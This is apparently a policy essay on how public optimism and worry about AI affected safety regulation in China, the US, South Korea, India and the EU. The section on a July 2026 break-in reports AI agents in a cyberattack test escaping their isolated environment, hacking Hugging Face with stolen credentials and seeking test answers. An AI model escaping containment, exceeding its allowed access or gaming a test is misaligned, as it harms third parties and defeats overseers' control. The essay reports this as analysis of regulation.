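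Online anger has probably shaped at least one AI rule. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms set deadlines so tight that riders sped through traffic and had accidents. The article caused an outcry, and the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to protect workers' pay, rest and working hours. The timing doesn't prove that the outcry led to the rules, since the government was also disciplining technology companies for its own reasons. Still, a public that liked technology objected to a specific, visible harm, and a safety measure addressing it followed.

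Caution about more distant risks has come mainly from specialists and officials. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how prominent Chinese AI thinkers built the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the government's growing interest in safety largely to progress in the technology, but also to groups inside China that brought the issue to leaders' attention. In early 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned at Davos against unrestrained AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that the Politburo then held its first dedicated meeting on AI since 2018. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always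 remain under human control".

These insiders disagree about how much law China needs. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted model AI laws, while two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for one. Companies take part too, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists businesses among the bodies that helped prepare the latest safety framework. The changes to the companion rule also seem to fit Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, in which firms do best on technical details that few people follow. The changes removed the requirement for a human to step in, which would have been hard to meet at scale, but strengthened the protection of children, which any parent can understand.

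### The four links in China

The Chinese evidence only partly supports the claim that optimism lowers perceived risk and, in turn, demand for safety measures. Students who expected AI to do good mostly dismissed the danger of extinction, as the claim predicts, but they still worried about surveillance. Their views on a pause also fit the claim, but their views on regulation in general do not. The best test would compare hopeful and worried people within one Chinese sample on their support for a measure with a downside, such as a delayed product.

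Public demand for safety measures puts pressure on the Chinese government through complaints, fear of unrest and expert advice rather than votes. Optimism could still weaken that pressure if contented users complain less. But the state would still have reason to regulate, because it wants to control information whatever people think of AI. China also combines extensive rules with rapid deployment. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. Many of China's rules make that expansion politically safer for the government without slowing it.

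We cannot infer from China how public optimism would affect AI safety rules in a democracy. In a democracy, an opposition party can take up a neglected worry, journalists can keep an accident in the news, and campaigners can organise openly. Optimism might weaken all of these, or it might matter little because a worried minority can sustain them. A democratic government also has less reason than Beijing to regulate AI to protect its own hold on power, so it may depend more on public pressure. If so, optimism could weaken safety rules more in a democracy than it appears to have done in China.

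## The United States: a worried public and little federal law

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, although the American public is among the most worried about AI in international surveys, elections are competitive, and campaigners can organise openly. Since late 2025 the White House has tried to override state AI laws while offering companies only a voluntary framework. One would expect the United States to have many safety rules if democratic governments made them mainly because voters pressed for them.

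### Worry rose early and then levelled off

In 2021, 37% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2026 the share was 52%. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that the share who were more excited than concerned halved over the same period, from 18% to 9%. Concern had already reached 52% by the summer of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular, and has stayed near half since. Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, which may account for a little of the rise. Congress has therefore had three years to respond to a public that is about half mainly worried about AI.

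Strong feelings about AI are also mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey from October 2026 that Roser cites, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In a September poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People with strong views are the most likely to vote or protest over an issue, so these figures suggest that any political pressure would come mostly from people who are worried about AI.

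Both parties share the worry, and majorities in both want more regulation:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2026) | 56% | – | 49% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, February–March 2026) | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator, October 2026) | 74% | 56% | 61% |

The middle row comes from The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, and the last from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. In Annenberg's survey, the parties are only 7 points apart on concern but 24 on regulation. A Republican can fear AI and still dislike regulation, so beliefs about government probably explain more of the party gap on regulation than concern about AI does.

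In Annenberg's survey, 83% of Americans who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Another 53% of the very positive group thought the current level of regulation was about right. The 40-point gap is five times as wide as the gap between heavy users of AI and non-users in Annenberg's summer survey, which confirms that use is a poor proxy for optimism. The very positive group was only about 7% of the 1,330 respondents, but sampling error could explain only a small part of the gap.

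This is some of the clearest evidence that hopeful people want less regulation. But even a large shift in mood might not change the majority view. If all the very pessimistic respondents, 22% of the sample, became very optimistic and adopted that group's views on regulation, the share saying the government had done too little would fall by about 9 points (0.22 × 40), from 65% to 56%, which is still a majority.

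### The fight over who may regulate

Federal policymakers have spent much of their effort on whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republicans tried to revive the idea (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress did not pass it.

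President Trump then turned to executive power, in steps described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws, and no court has yet settled the matter.

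The main proposals in Congress have combined new duties for AI developers with limits on state regulation. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would also have required the largest developers to be audited twice a year. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

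The sponsors then moved the safety provisions into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about those models, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

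In November Trahan proposed changing that last part to "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones. If federal law gave a company 72 hours to report a serious incident and a state gave it 24, the original text would block the state's shorter deadline. Floor preemption would allow the 24-hour deadline, but a state deadline of a week would give way to the federal one.

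None of this has become law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, the House passed a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What the states have done

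California and New York have the most important state laws on severe risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of such risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, but both impose binding duties on catastrophic risks, which China addresses mainly through guidance.

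Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take care to avoid discrimination when using AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026. The new law relies on notices to the people affected and, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, drops many safety and testing requirements.

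| Measure | Main effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order | Federal lawsuits against state AI laws, and loss of some broadband money | In force, with no court ruling yet |
| FTC policy statement | Would treat conflicting state AI laws as void | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, transparency and incident reports for leading developers | Not passed; sponsors are revising its limits on states |
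| California's frontier AI law | Published risk plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reporting | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Care against discrimination | Replaced by a weaker law in May 2026 |

### Why worry has not become federal law

Until recently, few Americans chose candidates based on AI. In July 2026, candidates were not clearly winning or losing on the issue alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Navigator Research found that by October more people wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but inflation and the economy still came first. Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was "rarely the headline issue" of the campaign.

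An exit poll at the November midterm elections seems to contradict this. Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. However, the question combined two topics, and people often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly. A voter angry about an electricity bill could have given that answer without thinking about AI safety.

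Voters find it harder to reward or punish either party over AI when they see little difference between the two. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, a larger share than in any other area. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sees an opening for whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach. But the similarity also protects both parties from voters who want strict rules.

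The dispute over state powers has made agreement even harder. AI companies want a single set of national rules, and some will accept audits to get it. Most House Democrats do not want to give up state laws in exchange for federal rules that might be weaker. Nearly everyone in this dispute can claim to want regulation, so Congress cannot tell which side to take from a poll showing that two-thirds of Americans want more of it.

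Low trust in the federal government adds to the difficulty. In the Ipsos survey, fewer than a third of Americans trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, and in Annenberg's, only 52% wanted it to take the lead over the states. Distrust seems to change the kind of regulator people want more than it reduces their demand for rules. Americans most trust independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI, according to Navigator Research. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. No such agency exists, and creating one would require an act of Congress.

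The best-known argument against regulation is competition with China, but supporters of regulation use it too. Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to keep the United States the global leader in AI. Voters may care less about the race than politicians do. According to Stanciuc, polls in Iowa and Ohio found that people put AI safety ahead of competing with China. The argument probably persuades officials more than voters, because officials would be blamed if the country fell behind.

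### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of political committees with opposite aims spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Both used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
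| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on Alex Bores in New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in favour |

"Pro-safety" and "pro-innovation" AI committees spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Much of the early money came from groups that favour regulation. By late June, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million and pro-innovation groups $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The known totals are incomplete. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation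 Needed, which tracks such spending, lists $80.8 million in the network's filings. One affiliate does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million (42%) went to the race involving Bores, a New York state legislator who helped write the RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted it.

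In the general election, both networks mostly avoided contested races. One exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that year, so these defeats do not prove that AI money repels voters.

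Political spending might also deter lawmakers from regulating, which win rates don't measure. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its committees. AI committees copied that model. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid an $8 million attack, the industry gets what it wanted before anyone votes. Nobody can count such decisions, but the threat should be weaker after November, because the side that crypto and AI committees supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result (White, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026). Crypto supplied about two-thirds of the two industries' combined spending, so these results only partly reflect the AI industry's efforts.

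### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

An accident in July 2026 tested whether a visible failure would turn American worry about AI into pressure for safety measures. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for answers to the test.

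The direct damage was small, but an AI company had lost control of its systems and they had attacked a third party. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It gave critics of the industry a vivid example, and lawmakers already had draft bills. Birkland's work on focusing events suggests that an accident is most likely to change policy under these conditions.

Public opinion moved little after the break-in. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who wanted more AI regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%. This is the best comparison available, but ten months of news about jobs and data centres could also explain the rise. Annenberg's summer survey, which ended two days before OpenAI's announcement, found that most AI users and most non-users already thought the government had done too little, so few people were left to persuade.

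Half of voters said AI was moving too fast in a September poll, Gold reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). In an October poll, 64% of Americans said the same, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The polls surveyed different groups, so the 14-point difference does not measure a change in opinion, and treating it as one could make an effect look larger than it is.

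Officials reacted more visibly than the public did:

- **Congress.** Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. But they drew it from their June draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports, so the break-in cannot explain its contents. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. It has not passed.
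- **The FTC.** In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began in the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It was relying on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.
- **California.** Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November.
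- **OpenAI.** The company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also published technical reports on the incident.

The Sanders and Casar bill goes further than most voters seem to want. Americans prefer to slow AI development, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* The FTC's role is odd because it had proposed in July to declare some state AI laws void. Evidently, an administration that opposes new AI rules can still use existing ones against a company after an embarrassing failure.

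California's lawsuit could change company behaviour most directly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

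The suit also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It might instead count every user whom OpenAI misled, which would make the penalty far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, a binding order on how it tests models would probably matter more than a $400,000 fine.

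The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is right, the public knew of at most about a third of them. Unlike a tanker running aground, a failure inside an AI company can stay hidden until the company reports it or someone outside notices the damage. Weak public pressure after such failures may therefore reflect a lack of information as much as tolerance, which makes incident-reporting laws more important than their modest penalties suggest.

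### Voters against data centres

Americans have put far more pressure on data centres than on the companies that design AI. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the industry in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and others banned them outright, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion site, also voted to recall the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it.

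Opposition to new data centres had been strong for months. In Annenberg's survey in February and March, 49% opposed them in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. In the November exit polls, 76% said they would oppose one in their community. Much of the difference may come from the earlier survey's neutral option, because opponents made up 70% of those who took a side.

The salience of data centres clearly did produce political pressure. In September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for them. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses, and Georgia's Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities, as Ruddock reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Goldman Sachs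 estimated that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity. Voters also had other concerns, including grocery prices and the Trump administration's conduct, so data centres did not decide these elections alone.

Residents mostly object to data centers' noise, their use of water and electricity, and the loss of land. Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. A company could comply with all of those laws and still use its data center to train a dangerous model. The moratorium might still delay dangerous systems, along with useful ones, by limiting computing power, or companies might build in places with less opposition.

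Local anger at data centers could reduce pressure for safety measures, because a politician can now oppose "AI" by voting against a data center without taking a position on testing or audits. But officials have also learned from the campaigns that they can lose an election over AI. Casar called the revolt an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and wants to use it to win support for limits on AI systems themselves.

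### Irrelevant, or slow?

A sceptic could read the American record as proof that public worry has little effect on policy. About half the country has been mainly concerned about AI since 2023, yet Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced models. Colorado weakened its AI Act while nearly two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little. After the break-in, federal officials relied on powers they already had, and the company chose its own remedies.

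Another reading is that public worry affects policy late and mostly outside Congress. California and New York passed safety laws, Attorney General Bonta, an elected official, sued OpenAI, and voters blocked data centres wherever they could. The parties may also be changing their positions, since the change to the FRONTIER Act that would protect stricter state laws came two weeks after the election. This reading fits the events of 2026 better, but the evidence for it is mostly the order of events. Bonta, for example, might have sued after such a break-in even if Californians had not been worried about AI.

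So far, worried Americans have been better at stopping proposals than at winning new rules. They have blocked data centres, and Congress has repeatedly failed to override state AI laws. The American bias towards the status quo also protects those laws. If Americans became much more hopeful about AI, the first effect might therefore be a successful federal override, and California and New York could lose rules that public worry had helped to protect. Even that is uncertain, because many state officials opposed the override to defend their own powers and would have had the same reason in a more optimistic country.

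## South Korea, India and the European Union: three laws and three moods

South Korea, India and the European Union hold competitive elections, so voters can punish politicians who ignore them. South Koreans and Indians are about equally unworried about AI, yet South Korea has a general AI law and India has only guidelines. The EU has the strictest rules of the three, and the public in some member states is much more worried.

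| | South Korea | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2025) | 16% | 19% | 29% in Germany, 50% in Italy |
| Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew, 2025) | 55% | 89% | 70% in Germany, 37% in Italy |
| Main AI policy | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Guidelines, published November 2025 | AI Act, in force since August 2024 |
| Largest fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | €35 million (about $41 million), or 7% of turnover if higher |
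| Position in December 2026 | No fines until at least January 2027 | New laws only a long-term option | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act imposes duties on three kinds of AI: high-impact, high-performance and generative (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

High-impact AI is AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and is used in an area the law names. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, school assessment, police use of fingerprints and faces, and decisions about jobs and loans. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) explains that companies must publish how they manage the risks of such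 a system, how they protect users and whom to contact about it. The government could have added areas by decree but chose not to, according to *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min).

High-performance AI means the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor it for accidents. Korean officials called these duties a world first. No other country had them in national law, but California's took effect three weeks earlier, and the EU has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU's strictest duties for such models start at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. Min expected very few models ever to reach the Korean threshold, though the number should grow as companies train larger ones.

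For generative AI, the main duties are to tell people that they are using AI and to label what it produces.

Penalties are the weakest part of the law. Foreign companies with annual revenue above 1 trillion won, for example, must appoint a representative in South Korea, but the maximum fine of 30 million won is less than 0.003% of their revenue. The government has also promised not to impose fines or open fact-finding investigations for at least a year, Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. An industry representative had asked for two to three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. The science ministry, which administers the law, refused to suspend the duties themselves, as Yoo (2025) notes in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. But in its own documents,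 the ministry said the delay was meant to have an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium", in Min's translation.

Many companies also don't know whether the law covers them. By September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to judge loan applications (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The bank could argue that it provides loans rather than an AI service, and so need not tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang wanted the government to rule out this reading. A few weeks earlier, a large business federation had requested 19 changes, including relief for AI that companies use only internally, which it believed faced the same rules as AI for customers (박,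 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). These opposite concerns show that the text is too vague to give either side much certainty about internal AI.

### Who wanted the Korean law

Lawmakers proposed the first version of the act in July 2020, and the final text merged 19 bills with support from both main parties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*. The government said it aimed to make South Korea more competitive in AI and to make AI trustworthy. Jo Incheol, one of the lawmakers behind the act, represents a district of Gwangju, which promotes itself as a centre of the AI industry. Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol Holds 'Policy Forum' Ahead of AI Basic Act Implementation* reports that Jo warned South Korea would fall behind if it failed to take the lead.

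The contents of the law match those aims. In the list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 of the 46 articles belong to the chapter on developing AI and building up the industry, while six set out what companies must do. Lawmakers exaggerate when they boast, as Lee notes, that 80 to 90% of the law promotes industry. The share is that high only if you count every article that doesn't set out a duty, including the definitions and penalties (40 of 46, or 87%). But later changes have gone in the same direction. The three articles that amendments had added by January 2026 all offer more support, either with the costs of using AI products or with research. The government also renamed the National AI Committee, which oversees AI policy, the National AI Strategy Committee.

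There are few signs that public demand played much part. The National Assembly passed the law on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, when few voters are likely to have been thinking about AI. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that earlier in 2024 around 60% of South Koreans favoured an independent authority to regulate generative AI, compared with more than 80% of Britons. South Koreans did not get one, since the ministry that enforces the law also promotes the industry.

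Public demand for AI regulation exists in South Korea, even if it did not produce the act. In a 2025 survey of 4,324 smartphone and internet users, which Son covered for the news site DigitalToday, about 75% wanted the government to intervene when generative AI services act against the public interest. Worry about false information had risen by almost 10 percentage points in a year. Agreement bias probably inflates the 75%, but it should affect both years about equally, so the rise is stronger evidence.

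South Korea has responded much more forcefully to harm that people could see. In 2024 it emerged that users of the messaging app Telegram had made sexual images with AI, mostly of underage girls. The same year, the country made even viewing sexually explicit deepfakes a crime. According to Lee, people who make them for distribution face up to five years in prison, while a company whose system produced such an image would face only the small fine under the AI Basic Act, and only for leaving off the label. South Koreans' generally relaxed view of AI did not prevent harsh rules once there were identifiable victims, but those rules mostly punish the people who misuse AI and place few demands on the companies that build it.

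Lawmakers have since proposed stricter duties for companies too. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026 they introduced nine amendments to the act (안, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 2026). One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security or public safety, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. A third would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work and manages staff, which addresses a common fear in South Korea about AI's effects on jobs. Others would ease the labelling rules. In November the government announced that it would rely on the act and existing laws before writing new ones, except where there are gaps, as in defence and security (서울신문, *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*, 2026).

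### India's guidelines

India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, after more than two years of preparation. According to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a subcommittee wrote a draft for consultation, the ministry received more than 2,500 submissions, and a new committee from government, universities and industry took over in July 2025. The consultation drew fewer than two submissions per million Indians. The new committee changed the draft substantially, and LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes the result as a hands-off policy.

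The guidelines rest on seven principles, or "sutras". The third is "Innovation over Restraint", under which responsible innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal. The seventh calls for safeguards against harm. An official summary, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), sets out the plan in three stages:

1. In the short term, create a group to coordinate AI policy and a committee of experts to advise it, look for gaps in existing laws and adopt voluntary measures against risk.
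2. In the medium term, publish common standards, run a national database of AI incidents and amend existing laws where necessary.
3. In the long term, adopt new laws for new risks.

Some of the recommendations would be real safety measures if the government carried them out. For instance, the committee wants compulsory human oversight of AI in sensitive sectors to reduce the risk of losing control of it. But the guidelines create no legal duties, and the summary acknowledges that voluntary frameworks cannot be legally enforced.

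India's main official reason for not writing an AI law is that its laws on data protection, consumer rights, online platforms and crime already cover many of the risks. But the same summary describes an "urgent need" for a full review of those laws, which weakens the argument. Unsettled questions include who is liable when a system passes through several companies and how to treat AI that acts on its own.

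### Public mood, growth or weak regulators?

India looks like the best case for the claim that optimism weakens pressure for safety measures, because its public is relaxed and its rules are the lightest of the three. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that 89% of Indian adults trust their country to regulate AI, including 71% who trust it "a lot".

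But only 14% of Indian adults had heard a lot about AI, according to Pew figures quoted by The Living Library. Since 89% trusted India to regulate it, at least 75% (89 − 14) did so without having heard a lot about it. This looks more like general faith in the government than a judgment about AI policy. It means officials faced little pressure for a strict law, but they would probably have met little public resistance to one either, since a slim majority of Indians in Google's poll chose regulation over innovation.

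The timing also counts against public mood as the cause. Earlier government advisories on AI were more prescriptive than the guidelines, according to EY's *AI governance guidelines*. Yet the Ipsos surveys show that Indians grew more nervous about AI between 2024 and 2025. A government following public opinion would have had more reason to tighten its policy than to relax it.

Growth policy explains more. The official summary ties AI to the goal of making India a developed country by 2047, and the government is subsidising access to more than 38,000 specialised AI chips, with a target of 100,000. *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025) quotes the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, who, when the ministry launched the guidelines, presented the decision not to lead with regulation as deliberate. Ordinary Indians seem to share this priority, since they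 showed only a weak preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. If so, the government and the public may want the same thing without either having persuaded the other.

India's limited regulatory capacity probably matters too. Responsibility for AI is spread over many agencies, and the committee recommended training regulators to use AI responsibly and police to detect AI-related crimes. People harmed by AI often have no effective way to complain. A law as detailed as the EU's would achieve little under those conditions. But limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because India did impose binding rules on deepfakes.

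In November 2023 a deepfake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry in India. In February 2026 the Indian government introduced rules on AI-generated content, including faster deadlines for platforms to remove harmful material. The outcry may not have been the decisive reason, but deepfakes had clearly become a public problem, and women are their most frequent targets, according to the Press Information Bureau's summary. The rules were also relatively easy to introduce because they extended India's existing system for regulating online platforms. India, like South Korea, has a hopeful public and binding rules against a visible harm, but much weaker rules for the developers of powerful models.

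### How Europe got the strictest law

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, 2025). The Act bans some uses, unlike South Korea's law. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, face the strictest requirements. Chatbots and similar systems mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and most other systems face no new rules.

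Ordinary Europeans had little direct part in writing the act. Before proposing it in 2021, the European Commission held a public consultation that drew 1,215 responses, fewer than three for every million people in the EU. Of these, 406 came from individuals and 352 from companies and business associations. Politicians could reasonably assume that voters would approve of the result, but so could politicians in the United States, where Congress has passed no such law.

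Europeans are not especially hostile to AI either. In 2026, 35% of people in continental Europe thought AI was already affecting society negatively, compared with 50% of Americans, according to Social Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know. So greater worry cannot explain why the EU has a general AI law and the United States does not. The EU's act also applies equally in Germany and Italy, although Italians are far more worried.

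The way the EU works offers a better explanation. Its greatest power is to write rules for a single market, and one AI law spares companies from following 27 national ones. Trust in the EU may also have made its role easier to accept. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that a median of 54% across nine member states trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, though only about four in ten did in Greece and Italy.

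### Why Europe postponed its own rules

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment known as the AI omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2027. It also gave high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, an extra year, until August 2028.

The official reason was practical. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to measure and document this. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), those standards were late and several countries had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the law, so a company could have broken the rules because nobody had told it how to comply.

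Industry lobbied for the delay. DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, called the postponement necessary in *AI omnibus* (2026). In a second statement on the same day, *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), it asked for deeper changes to help makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software compete.

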